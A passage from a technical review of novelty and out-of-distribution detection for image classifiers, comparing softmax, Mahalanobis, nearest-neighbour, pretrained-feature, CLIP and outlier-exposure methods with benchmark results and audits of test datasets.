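In 2019, Ahmed and Courville tested softmax probability and ODIN as novelty detectors, holding out each CIFAR-10 class in turn. Their classifiers, 28-layer Wide ResNets, labelled 96.03% of the known test images correctly. Softmax probability reached an average precision of only 34.92%, compared with 10% for chance, and ODIN reached 36.63%. Ahmed and Courville fixed ODIN's temperature at 1,000 and its pixel shift at 0.00005 for every experiment instead of tuning them on novel images.

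Average precision depended heavily on which class was held out. It was 49.11% for deer, 46.55% for birds, 25.39% for dogs and 14.13% for automobiles. Automobiles were probably hard to flag because "truck" was an obvious label for them. Accuracy on the known classes stayed between 95.6% and 97.1% whichever class was held out, so it gave no indication of these differences.

Ahmed and Courville suspected that classifiers do well on test images by using shallow cues. If only one known animal is furry, for example, a network can recognise it by the texture of its fur and ignore its shape, and will then give the same label to a furry animal of a different shape. They tried to encourage better features by adding a second task, predicting how far an image had been rotated. Both tasks used the same features, but each had its own final layer, and training minimised

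loss = classification loss + λ × rotation loss

with λ set to 0.5 for CIFAR-10, the value that gave the best classification accuracy on validation images. The classification layer trained only on upright images, so the network did not have to give a rotated cat the same output as an upright one.

The extra task raised average precision from 34.92% to 40.22% and accuracy from 96.03% to 96.83%. Most of the benefit came from a few classes. Average precision rose from 38.06% to 53.12% with cats held out and from 40.91% to 52.39% with frogs, but by only about one point with ships or deer.

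Ahmed and Courville then tried a change that improves accuracy but has no obvious reason to improve the features. During training, they blanked out a random 16 by 16 pixel square near the centre of each image. Accuracy rose to 96.27%, while average precision fell by half a point to 34.41%. That drop is smaller than the variation between their training runs, though they read it as a sign that masking harms detection. The experiment does show that accuracy can improve without detection improving.

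Rotation prediction helped much less with the groups of similar ImageNet classes. Average precision rose from 21.20% to 22.90% on spiders, where chance is 16.67%, and from 21.54% to 21.66% on cars, where chance is 10%. Recognizing a spider's rotation requires little knowledge of its species. The classifiers also had trouble with the known classes in these groups, where accuracy was much lower, at about 68% for spiders and 77% for cars.

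### Whether better classifiers are better detectors

Two years later, Vaze and colleagues trained three methods on standard benchmarks, each of which splits a dataset into known and novel classes, and found a correlation of 0.95 between classification accuracy and detection AUROC. Some of this correlation probably reflects differences between the datasets, because handwritten digits are easier than photographs for both classifiers and detectors.

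Their ImageNet experiment avoids this problem by using the same 1,000 known classes throughout. The correlation across networks of many designs was 0.88 when the novel classes resembled the known ones and 0.63 when they did not. Within the ResNet family alone, it was at least 0.99 in both cases.

Vaze and colleagues also improved a detector by improving its classifier. On TinyImageNet, with 20 known classes and 180 novel ones, the published AUROC for softmax probability was 0.577. They trained a small network for longer, altered the training images more heavily and used label smoothing, which replaces the target of complete certainty with a slightly lower one. These changes raised the AUROC to 0.827, higher than either of the best specialised methods in their comparison. Using the maximum logit instead of softmax probability raised it to 0.830. The switch made more difference on CIFAR-10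 with six known classes, where it raised AUROC from 0.901 to 0.936.

They explain the link through calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it gives a label a probability of 80%. With unlimited data, standard training produces a calibrated classifier, so more accurate classifiers should tend to be better calibrated, and low confidence should be a better warning. But calibration describes only images of known classes and does not imply that confidence will be low on images of novel classes, so they assume part of what they need to show.

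More recent work finds that the link between a classifier's accuracy and its ability to detect novel images holds only up to a point. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on the same ImageNet images but in different ways, using eight sets of novel images. Among networks with accuracy up to 76.19%, the level of the original training recipe, more accurate ones tended to detect better, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that level the correlation was −0.08, which is too weak to suggest that higher accuracy does much harm but means that accuracy is almost no help in predicting which of two good classifiers will make the better detector.

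Krumpl and colleagues trace the decline to training techniques such as MixUp, which blends pairs of images and their labels, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. These techniques raise accuracy but also compress the features and narrow the range of the top logits, so known and novel images overlap more. Scores that rely on the outputs or on particular activations declined most, while those based on the geometry of the features were more stable.

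This helps reconcile the earlier results. The ResNets that Vaze and colleagues compared differ mainly in size, and a larger network may learn richer features that help with both tasks. Training changes such as masking the centre of an image or blending two images can improve accuracy in other ways. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in 54 networks of many designs. Accuracy and AUROC rose together among the less accurate networks, but above about 75% accuracy on ImageNet, AUROC varied much more, partly because the networks' pretraining data differed.

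The amount and quality of the training data also affect detection. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 3.1 million images, reports that accuracy and detection both fell as the researchers removed training images, especially when the novel images resembled the known ones. In *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), the classifiers learned from CIFAR-100 images with many wrong labels. Several methods designed to cope with such labels had similar accuracy but very different AUROCs, so a developer who wants a classifier to detect novelty has to measure detection directly.

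### Li and colleagues' objection

Li and colleagues argue that improving the classifier or the score cannot solve the basic problem, which is that these scores don't measure whether an image belongs to a new class. Scores based on logits measure whether the classifier is uncertain about which known label to choose, while scores based on features measure whether the image's features are unusual.

One demonstration used a network trained on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. It labelled 95% of the known test images correctly. With dogs as the novel class, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. The features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, because the network had needed only to separate cats from two kinds of vehicle. In a similar experiment, a smaller network trained on automobiles and trucks confidently labelled many dogs as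 trucks. Its confidence on dogs was nearly the same as on real trucks, so no confidence threshold could separate the two.

Li and colleagues tested how much information the features contain by training a linear classifier on the features of both known and novel test images. A real detector has no novel images to train on. Even with them, the classifier could not fully separate ImageNet's known classes from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of other ImageNet classes. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible. That is slightly too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might separate some features that a linear one cannot, but the error gives a reasonable idea of the limit.

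Distances also detect novelty less well when they include irrelevant features. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions in feature space that best separated a particular novel dataset from familiar images, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than 10 points on average. The useful directions varied between datasets, so a developer cannot know which to keep without novel images. For example, the directions that helped one network detect ImageNet-OOD made it worse at detecting textures and the plants and animals of iNaturalist.

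Fitting the known images' features more closely does not necessarily improve detection. The Mahalanobis score uses a covariance matrix estimated from the known images. When the researchers gradually replaced this matrix with one that weights all feature directions equally, the model fitted the known images less well but detected ImageNet-OOD images better.

Scores based on logits can fail on known images as well as novel ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several known classes, like the airport scene above, so classifiers are reasonably uncertain about them. When Li and colleagues used only such photographs as the known images, AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was about 0.6. Networks were also often confident about images from a novel class of striped textures, and the scores separated these from known images no better than chance.

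They then measured FPR95 for 14 networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, with ImageNet-OOD, textures and iNaturalist as the sources of novel images. With softmax probability, the networks accepted an average of 66.5% of the novel images. Maximum logit, energy and entropy, another measure of how evenly the probability is spread, also averaged more than 60%. These are poor results for a safeguard, though better than the 95% that a score unrelated to novelty would accept.

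One common remedy is to estimate epistemic uncertainty, for example by training several networks and checking whether they disagree. Li and colleagues argue that this uncertainty is still about the known labels. As training data grows, the networks that fit it increasingly agree, even though novel classes still exist. In an experiment with airplanes, dogs and trucks, they estimated uncertainty about the weights of a classifier's final layer. Detection got worse as they added images of the known classes, until it was close to a single ordinary network's. Combining scores did not reliably help either. Adding softmax probability to the Mahalanobis score improved the detection of textures for some networks but gave no clear advantage on the other two datasets.

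### Where the scores work

These scores come with no guarantee, but they can still work when novel images happen to produce uncertain outputs or unusual features. This is more likely when the features needed to tell the known classes apart also describe the novel ones. To classify 100 species of bird, for example, a network must use features such as bill shape and breast colour, and an unfamiliar species may have a combination of these that matches none of the known ones. A network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks has only one animal class, so it can ignore everything that distinguishes one animal from another.

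Vaze and colleagues provide a good test of this idea. They trained a classifier on 100 bird species and divided other species into easier and harder groups by how many labelled attributes they shared with the known ones. Because ImageNet contains some of the same species, they pretrained the network on pictures of places instead, without labels. The maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.883 on the easier species and 0.793 on the harder ones. In a similar test with aircraft models, the AUROC was 0.907 on the easier group and 0.823 on the harder one. These scores are well above chance but far below what a safeguard would need to work alone.

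In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) responds directly to Li and colleagues and describes the two lines of work as complementary. One experiment removed each of four document types in turn from a document classifier's training data and trained five networks each time. The Mahalanobis score reached AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94, and nearest-neighbour distance did about as well. A linear classifier trained with labelled novel examples scored between 0.96 and 0.99. It took as input the network's responses when parts of the network were switched off.

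The gap was much larger for newsgroup messages about Apple hardware, a class on which the detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60 and a classifier with labelled examples scored 0.88. Balachandran concludes that the network often contains information about novelty that detectors fitted only to known data fail to use. This supports the part of Li and colleagues' argument about irrelevant features. The results also show that the size of the problem varies greatly from class to class and can be fairly small, as it was for the documents. Because these experiments used documents and text, they provide little evidence about how often the problem is small for photographs of objects.

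### Results from 2026

*Dataset identity, not novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) tested many post-hoc detectors on 11 ImageNet networks and six network designs trained on CIFAR-100. The table gives average AUROC, with FPR95 in brackets. The near-novelty set for ImageNet includes the harder classes chosen by Vaze and colleagues, and the one for CIFAR-100 consists of CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. These are cross-dataset tests, so differences between the datasets may contribute to the scores.

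| Score | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 0.772 (73%) | 0.852 (54%) | 0.781 (79%) | 0.750 (84%) |
| Maximum logit | 0.755 (71%) | 0.844 (50%) | 0.786 (78%) | 0.768 (82%) |
| Energy | 0.718 (73%) | 0.785 (57%) | 0.785 (78%) | 0.770 (82%) |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.761 (77%) | 0.897 (44%) | 0.780 (79%) | 0.801 (74%) |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.799 (64%) | 0.923 (34%) | 0.754 (82%) | 0.812 (69%) |

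Feature-based scores do best on far novelty, but no score does well on near novelty. Even the best near-novelty result, for Mahalanobis++ on ImageNet, involves accepting 64% of the novel images. Lee and Kang reduced this to 60% with their own score, which also considers how much an image's distances to the classes differ. On CIFAR-100, softmax probability did slightly worse on far novelty than on near novelty, as one would expect if uncertainty between known labels does not necessarily grow as images become less familiar.

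Despite the case for keeping the size of the logits, maximum logit and energy had lower AUROCs on ImageNet than softmax probability, although maximum logit had a slightly better FPR95. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024), however, had found that scores sensitive to feature size consistently showed promise in large tests. The choice of network may explain the difference. On a ResNet-50 with the older training recipe, Lee and Kang measured an AUROC of 0.889 for maximum logit on far novelty, compared with 0.846 for softmax probability. Across all 11 networks, energy's AUROC ranged from 0.525 to 0.904. An operator who picks a score because it did well on another classifier may therefore get a detector that hardly works.

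Heidari, Veasey and Tepper (2026), in *The Geometry Is the Memory*, instead split a single dataset, treating 80 CIFAR-100 classes as known and the other 20 as novel. They repeated the test with five orderings of the classes. The features came from a large network pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has many thousands of classes. Energy, computed from a linear classifier trained on the known classes, had an AUROC of 0.895 and an FPR95 of 53%. Relative Mahalanobis had an AUROC of 0.887 and an FPR95 of 55%. Plain Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance had lower AUROCs, at 0.722 and 0.718.

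The gap between the two Mahalanobis scores suggests that developers can reduce the influence of irrelevant features without any novel images. Li and colleagues had found almost no benefit from relative Mahalanobis in similar networks on ImageNet. The results may differ because their networks were trained on the known classes, whereas the general-purpose features here were not adapted to those classes and probably contained more variation unrelated to them. The CIFAR-100 results may overstate detection performance, because ImageNet-21k is so broad that pretraining probably included many of the supposedly novel classes.

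The same detectors did much worse on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. With 160 known classes and 40 novel ones, relative Mahalanobis had the highest AUROC (0.768) but an FPR95 of 80%. Energy had an FPR95 of 88%, and nearest-neighbour distance was close to chance. Heidari and colleagues note that renditions of different classes share artistic styles, which makes the classes harder to separate in the network's features.

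## Detectors that draw on outside images

Most of the detectors described so far learn only from images of the known classes, which limits the features they can learn. But the developer of a cat and dog classifier can easily obtain millions of other photographs. The developer can use them to train the network that computes the features, or to show the classifier examples of what it should reject.

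### Features from a network trained elsewhere

In 2021, Xiao and colleagues proposed a detector that takes its features from a network already trained on ImageNet instead of learning them from the known images. They argue that novelty detection is usually a side task, which hardly justifies the 1,000 or more passes through the data that contrastive training often takes. Networks trained on ImageNet are free to download. Theirs is a ResNet-50 trained without class labels by a version of SimCLR, and its weights stay unchanged. The developer runs the known images through the network once, groups their features into a few clusters, and computes one covariance matrix for all the clusters. An image's novelty score is the Mahalanobis distance from its features to the nearest cluster.

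The table compares average AUROCs in one-class tests. The first row gives the best result on each dataset from detectors that learned their features from the known images.

| Source of the features | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | Cats versus dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known images only, best method for each dataset | 0.943 | 0.958 | 0.896 |
| ImageNet, trained with labels | 0.862 | 0.902 | 0.894 |
| ImageNet, trained without labels | 0.938 | 0.944 | 0.948 |

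On pets, the frozen network halved the remaining error. On CIFAR-10 it came close to CSI, and on Fashion-MNIST it was slightly worse than features learned by predicting rotations. An ordinary ImageNet classifier did worse than the label-free network on all three datasets. Xiao and colleagues think this is because a classifier mainly keeps the information that helps predict ImageNet's labels.

The training method and network size also affected detection. On the 20 groups of CIFAR-100, AUROC ranged from 0.895 to 0.926 across five ways of training without labels, and the network with the best ImageNet accuracy was not the best detector. Using a deeper network raised AUROC to 0.940, while doubling the width instead lowered it to 0.872. The wider network probably did worse because it produces 4,096 features per image, and each group has only 2,500 training images for estimating how those features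 vary.

Frozen features did less well when all of CIFAR-10 was known and the novel images came from CIFAR-100. Their AUROC was 0.817, compared with 0.892 for CSI, which was trained on the 50,000 known images.

*Anomaly Detection via Reverse Distillation from One-Class Embedding* (Deng and Li, 2022) combines frozen features with reconstruction. A frozen network pretrained on ImageNet computes features at several depths, a trainable block compresses them into a short code, and a second network learns to restore the features from the code. Training uses only known images, so the restored features should be less accurate for novel ones. The novelty score is one minus the cosine similarity between the original and restored features, summed over all positions in the image.

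This autoencoder works on features instead of pixels. It scored 0.950 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.865 on CIFAR-10, where the best pixel-based reconstruction method described earlier reached 0.717. Most of that gain probably comes from the features, since Xiao and colleagues got 0.862 on CIFAR-10 by measuring distances between the features of an ImageNet classifier. On manufacturing defects, the autoencoder's average AUROC was 0.985 over 15 kinds of product and material.

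### Larger networks

Networks trained without labels have since become much larger. DINOv3, for example, was trained on about 1.7 billion images. In May 2026, Barkley and colleagues tested their single-Gaussian score, which needs no class labels, on three sizes of DINOv3. The table below gives the AUROCs. In its last two rows, the known images come from 200 ImageNet classes. SSB-hard contains the harder ImageNet classes that Vaze and colleagues selected, and NINCO is another set of images that resemble the known ones.

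| Known images | Novel images | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.864 | 0.923 | 0.970 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard | 0.714 | 0.795 | 0.865 |
| ImageNet-200 | NINCO | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.908 |

Larger networks are much better at detecting near novelty, but size doesn't help with house numbers, which even the smallest network separates almost perfectly. Newer networks are not always better. The medium-sized DINOv2, from the previous generation, scored 0.952 on CIFAR-100, higher than the medium-sized DINOv3, but only 0.829 on house numbers.

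Barkley and colleagues also tried a more elaborate score, ReSCOPED, which tests whether an image's features are typical of the known images. It trains a small diffusion model on the features z of known images to estimate s(z), the gradient of their log density, and then computes

T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / κ(z)

where κ(z) measures how sharply the log density curves at z. For a standard Gaussian with d dimensions, s(z) is −z and κ(z) is d, so T is about 1 at a typical point and 0 at the centre. The novelty score depends on how unusual an image's T is among the known images. With the small network, the Gaussian beat ReSCOPED by 0.093 on average over the two ImageNet tests. With the large one, the difference was 0.005.

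The choice between these two scores therefore seems to matter less as the features improve. Barkley and colleagues did not run one-class tests, so it is unclear how much DINOv3 would improve on the 2021 results for clothing and pets.

Better features still leave errors that a better novelty score may not fix. In their test, Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers on both known and novel images, using the features of 12 networks. With features from the largest network, DINOv2 ViT-G/14, the error in separating ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD was still above 5% (an AUROC below 0.95). They consider this error impossible for any novelty score to remove using these features. Across the 12 networks, the error shrank very slowly as network size increased.

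Scores computed without examples of novel images did worse than the linear classifier at every size. With the maximum logit and a threshold that accepted 95% of known images, ViT-G/14 accepted 45% of the ImageNet-OOD images, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet accepted 80%.

### Novel to the task but not to the network

ImageNet's 1,000 classes include more than a hundred breeds of dog, several kinds of cat, and various trucks, ships and frogs. When cats are the known class and dogs the novel one, the detector's known images contain no dogs, but the network that computes its features has trained on thousands of them. The AUROC of 0.948 on pets therefore does not measure how well the system would flag an animal absent from all its training data.

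This overlap can raise scores. Some of the 54 networks that Li and colleagues compared were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its images. For the best of these networks, AUROC on ImageNet-OOD jumped while accuracy on the known classes hardly changed. Some of the jump may come from the variety of ImageNet-21K rather than from the novel classes in it, but Li and colleagues treat the jump as a special case because of the overlap.

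The one-class results fit the same explanation. Frozen features helped most with pets, which are common in ImageNet, and did not help with small greyscale pictures of clothing. However, the cat and dog photographs are also closer to ImageNet's in size and style. The benefit does not appear to come from labels for the novel class, because the ImageNet classifier, which was trained with dog and cat labels, did worse than the network trained without any.

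Whether overlap is a problem in use depends on which images the classifier is likely to receive. If people send photographs of airplanes or furniture to a cat and dog classifier, the network's earlier training on such things is an advantage. The same network will run in the deployed system, so a test on common objects gives a fair idea of how it will handle them. Such training is legitimate because the detector still has no examples marked as novel.

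The overlap matters when someone uses such a test to predict performance on things rare or missing in large photograph collections, such as an undescribed insect, a new disease or an unfamiliar type of vehicle. Related training images may still help, because features that distinguish a hundred breeds of dog probably describe another breed fairly well, but they may also help very little. In the skin-disease experiment by Kunwor and colleagues, even the general-purpose network separated the unfamiliar conditions poorly.

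Overlap also affects comparisons between methods. CSI was trained only on CIFAR-10, so its score reflects what a detector can learn from the known images, while DINOv3's score also reflects training on 1.7 billion other images. An operator choosing between them may care only about which score is higher, but a researcher can't compare the two scores to judge whether a training method produces features that carry over to new classes.

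### Comparing an image with labelled examples

One way to limit the overlap is to choose test classes that the pretraining labels do not include. *Semantic Novelty Detection via Relational Reasoning* (Cappio Borlino, Bucci and Tommasi, 2022) did this with textures and with everyday objects shown in photographs, sketches and paintings. None of the known or novel classes were among ImageNet's 1,000.

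Their detector, ReSeND, is meant for small devices and for settings where privacy rules restrict training on the known images. It needs a support set, which is a collection of labelled images of the known classes, but it does not train on them. Instead, it learns in advance from pairs of ImageNet images to judge whether two images show the same class. A network computes the features of both images, and a second network, a small transformer, turns the two feature vectors into a similarity σ between 0 and 1. Training minimises

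loss = Σ_m (σ_m − l_m)²

where l_m is 1 if the images in pair m share a class and 0 if they do not. The developer then averages the features of each known class in the support set to get one prototype per class. ReSeND compares a new image with every prototype, applies softmax to the similarities, and uses one minus the highest result as the novelty score. Adding a class requires only a new prototype.

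The softmax reintroduces a familiar weakness, because an image of known classes can get the same score as an image of an unknown one. Suppose the known classes are cats and dogs. An image with similarities of 0.9 to cat and 0.1 to dog gets a score of 0.31, and an airplane with similarities of 0.1 to both gets 0.5. A photograph of a cat beside a dog, with similarities of 0.9 to both, would also get 0.5.

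With 25 known and 25 novel classes, ReSeND had an AUROC of 0.780 on photographs, 0.735 on paintings and 0.623 on sketches. On textures, with 23 known and 24 novel classes, it scored 0.691. It beat the seven other pretrained networks on all four image types, but these results are weak for a safeguard. On photographs, it accepted 80% of novel images at the usual threshold. Cappio Borlino and colleagues had compared each image only with class prototypes, which turned out to put the other networks at a disadvantage.

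*Large Class Separation is not what you need* (Lu, D'Ascenzi and colleagues, 2023) added a nearest-neighbour score on the frozen features of an ImageNet classifier. The score averaged 0.764 over the four tests, compared with 0.699 for ReSeND. It uses every image in the support set, so it needs about 4,100 comparisons per image instead of 25. Its advantage disappeared when the known and test images differed in style, for example with photographs in the support set and sketches as test images. Nearest neighbour then averaged 0.642 and ReSeND 0.649.

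Lu and colleagues also found that ReSeND's average improved from 0.699 to 0.711 when its training stopped pushing "same" and "different" pairs apart once they were on the correct sides of a small margin. They think that strong separation on ImageNet produces features that transfer less well to other classes.

Their results suggest that training without labels is not always better. SimCLR features with class prototypes averaged 0.500, no better than chance, although Xiao and colleagues had done very well with a later version of SimCLR. The two groups used different networks, scores and known classes, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the gap.

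Cappio Borlino, Lu and Tommasi (2024), in *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, built a larger benchmark, OODDB, which covers textures, aerial images, scenes, car models and everyday objects in six visual styles. About half the classes in each dataset are known. OODDB's *OOD Detection Benchmark* page recommends averaging results over three random divisions of the classes into known and novel. Known and novel test images always come from the same dataset, so a detector cannot succeed by recognising the camera or the image format.

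When the support and test images had the same style, the improved version of ReSeND averaged 0.660. Nearest neighbour on DINOv2 features averaged 0.798, and prototypes averaged 0.790. Using ten cluster centres per class instead of one prototype raised the average to 0.815 and kept the number of comparisons fairly small. Even so, the detector accepted 63% of novel images at the usual threshold. DINOv2 was also trained on 142 million images, which may have included some of these classes.

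Cappio Borlino and colleagues also tested fine-tuning the network, which means continuing to train it on the support set. Fine-tuning raised DINOv2's average AUROC to 0.886 when the style stayed the same. When the style changed, AUROC rose from 0.713 to 0.748, but the share of novel images accepted also rose, from 81% to 83%. The fine-tuned features placed novel images closer to the known ones. Averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned networks produced higher AUROCs than either network alone, at 0.891 for the same style and 0.786 for a new one.

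Fine-tuning reduced performance in an easier test, where all 1,000 ImageNet classes were known and the novel images came from other datasets. The best fine-tuned version of DINOv2 had an AUROC of 0.904, compared with 0.925 for the frozen network. Together, these results support fine-tuning when the novel classes are similar to the known ones and the images resemble those in the support set. The case for it is weaker when conditions will change or the novel classes are very different.

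### Matching images to class names

A vision-language model can describe the known classes without any images of them. CLIP, the model in most of this work, learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions. One part turns an image into a vector v, another turns text into a vector t, and training gives matching images and captions a high cosine similarity. To build a detector, the developer enters the names of the known classes. In the version that Cappio Borlino and colleagues describe, the novelty score is

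score(x) = −max_i sim(v(x), t_i)

where t_i is the vector for the name of class i. An image gets a high score if it matches none of the names well. Researchers call the method maximum concept matching.

Because a name has no visual style, the name-matching score does not depend on whether the known classes were photographed or drawn. Name matching had the highest AUROC on OODDB when the style changed, at 0.817, ahead of every fine-tuned network. It was weak on textures, aerial images and car models, probably because their names give the text encoder little information about how the images look. On those datasets, a developer with a support set should use the support set. CLIP's image features did much better than its text matching when compared with labelled images in the same style, but worse when the style differed.

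How well name matching works also depends on the kind of novel image. When the known classes were ImageNet's, it was among the best methods at flagging photographs of scenes, but it did much worse on textures and on the plants and animals of iNaturalist. Object names evidently help to separate a kitchen from the objects ImageNet covers, but help less with a pattern or an unfamiliar plant.

In 2025, Li and colleagues tested networks that were pretrained with CLIP and then fine-tuned on ImageNet's labels. With softmax probability as the score, a large one accepted 69% of ImageNet-OOD images at the usual threshold, compared with 77% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The experiment tested CLIP's image features and did not match images to class names, but it shows that training on captions leaves most near novelty undetected when the score measures only uncertainty between known labels.

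Overlap between test classes and training data is harder to rule out with CLIP than with ImageNet, because CLIP's training data is private and a caption can mention almost anything. CLIP may well have trained on thousands of captioned examples of a class missing from the developer's list of names. That training helps a detector flag common objects, but outsiders can't directly check whether a test class was new to the model.

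### Training on examples of novelty

Outside images can also stand in for the novel classes during training. In outlier exposure, the developer trains a classifier on labelled known images and on a separate set of outliers, and teaches it to be uncertain about the outliers. The loss is

loss = E_known[CE(p(x), y)] + α · E_outlier[CE(p(x′), u)]

where E stands for an average, p is the softmax output, y is the correct label, and u gives every known class the same probability. CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and α sets the weight of the outliers. With two classes, an output of 0.95 for dog and 0.05 for cat on an outlier costs 1.52, while an even split costs 0.69, the minimum. After training, an ordinary score such as softmax confidence can serve as the novelty score.

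Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure, using TIN-597 images as the outliers. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of six sets of novel images, which included CIFAR-100, house numbers, textures and scenes. It did not help with handwritten digits, probably because they look so different from the outliers.

The same training lowered the classifier's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, and by more than 10% on known classes under covariate shift. The covariate shift tests used photographs of the same classes from two other datasets and CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, fog and noise. Li and colleagues blame the loss, which rewards uncertainty over a wide range of images. The classifier may then treat a foggy picture of a truck like an outlier, even though "truck" is still the right label.

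This loss of accuracy is serious for a system that has to cope with changing weather or cameras. The experiment used one network design and one set of outliers, so the size of the loss may differ elsewhere. A developer who uses outlier exposure should therefore measure not only detection but also accuracy under the expected changes in conditions.

A more direct approach adds an output for "none of these" and trains it on the outliers. A classifier of cats and dogs then has three logits, and its novelty score is the probability of the third class. A two-class softmax has to divide all the probability between cat and dog, but with a third class, evidence against both animals can raise the novelty score. The network still has to learn from examples how to recognize that evidence.

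Li and colleagues tested this by training a network with keyboards and porcupines as the known classes and cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class, then testing it on the other CIFAR-100 classes. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, since they resemble cups, but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The experiment is an extreme case because it used only two known classes and two kinds of outlier. A broader set of outliers would cover more possible novelties, but the developer would still have to guess which to include.

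An extra class could work well for a food classifier whose users often upload selfies, because the developer can collect selfies and train on them. Li and colleagues give driving as an example where this is unrealistic, because a car encounters different unfamiliar objects each time.

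## Whether test scores measure recognition of new classes

A detector's score depends on which novel images researchers chose for the test. It may score well by detecting that those images came from a different camera rather than by recognizing a new class. It may also lose points for correctly accepting a known object that someone labelled novel. Several groups have audited the tests, and most of the problems they found affect one type of test much more than the others.

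### Dogs from the wrong dataset

*Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) examines a standard cross-dataset test that treats CIFAR-10 as known and TinyImageNet as novel. The two datasets share several classes, so a perfect score requires a detector to accept dogs from CIFAR-10 and reject dogs from TinyImageNet. The researchers reviewed TinyImageNet's 10,000 test images, first by class and then one by one, and relabelled 1,207 as known. The table gives the results of three published detectors on the original and relabelled tests.

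| Detector | FPR95, original | FPR95, relabelled | AUROC, original | AUROC, relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 0.46% | 55.0% | 0.998 | 0.888 |
| Energy | 1.56% | 50.6% | 0.995 | 0.904 |
| MCD, two classifiers trained to differ on outside images | 0.01% | 68.6% | 0.999 | 0.889 |

A detector that recognised only which dataset an image came from would have an FPR95 close to these. The relabelled test has 11,207 known images, and the threshold must accept 95% of them, or about 10,647. Only 10,000 are from CIFAR-10, so the detector must accept at least 647 of the 1,207 relabelled images, or 54%. If it cannot distinguish TinyImageNet's dogs from TinyImageNet's other objects, it will also accept about 54% of the novel images, close to the 55% that ODIN accepted.

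By the same reasoning, the AUROC should be about 0.95, because nearly 90% of the known images would still rank correctly. The measured AUROCs are lower, so the two tests probably also differed in another way, such as how the researchers shrank the images. Overlap also varies between datasets. Yang, Wang and colleagues found only 2 known images among LSUN's 10,000, but 1,305 among the 36,500 in Places365, another collection of scenes. Researchers still use the relabelled tests, for example in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

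Two datasets can differ detectably even when they contain the same classes. Researchers collected CIFAR-10.1, a set of new photographs of CIFAR-10's classes, to match the original test set as closely as they could. *CADet* (2022) reports that a learned similarity measure could still distinguish samples of the two with high confidence. That experiment compared groups of images, which is easier than judging a single image.

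Balachandran provides evidence about single images. With networks trained on CIFAR-10, the better of two feature-based scores had an AUROC of 0.80 or 0.77, depending on the network, when the novel images came from STL-10. But STL-10 shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. If STL-10's classes are equally common, a detector that responded only to new classes would perfectly separate a tenth of the STL-10 images from the CIFAR-10 images and do no better than chance on the rest, for an AUROC of about 0.55.

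Detectors react less when the collections match closely. ImageNet-V2 is a new collection of photographs of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) treated it as novel in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, and ten detectors had AUROCs between 0.545 and 0.589.

### New classes or new appearances

To find out which kind of shift a detector responds to, researchers need novel images that look like the known ones. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) assembled such a set for classifiers trained on ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes. They took images from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection those classes come from, so the known and novel images were collected in the same way. They removed classes that contain a known class or belong to one. They also removed all living things, because everyday categories such as "herbivore"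 overlap with species in ways the labels do not record. After 26 hours of checking by hand, they had 31,807 images in 637 classes.

They then tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. The table shows average AUROCs. The novel images always come from ImageNet-OOD, while the known images are either ordinary ImageNet photographs or pictures of the same classes in another style.

| Score | Ordinary photographs | Drawings, sculptures and other renditions | Sketches |
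|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 0.798 | 0.480 | 0.464 |
| Maximum logit | 0.805 | 0.404 | 0.410 |
| Energy | 0.799 | 0.389 | 0.399 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.648 | 0.378 | 0.307 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.593 | 0.369 | 0.263 |

When the known images were renditions or sketches, every AUROC was below 0.5, so a sketch of a known object usually got a higher novelty score than a photograph of an object from a new class. Softmax probability, the oldest score, was the least affected. None of the other eight detectors beat it by more than one point on ordinary photographs, although some had seemed much better on OpenImage-O, a set of novel images from a different source. One of these, ASH, which modifies the network's activations before the network computes the logits, beat softmax by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but trailed it by 0.3 points on ImageNet-OOD.

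Even the small gain from the maximum logit is doubtful. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky found that it ranked novel images about the same as softmax, but gave lower novelty scores to known images that the classifier had mislabelled. The lower scores raise AUROC because those images count as known, but they make the detector worse at catching the classifier's mistakes. When they counted every misclassified image as one to flag, softmax had an AUROC of 0.869 and the maximum logit 0.841.

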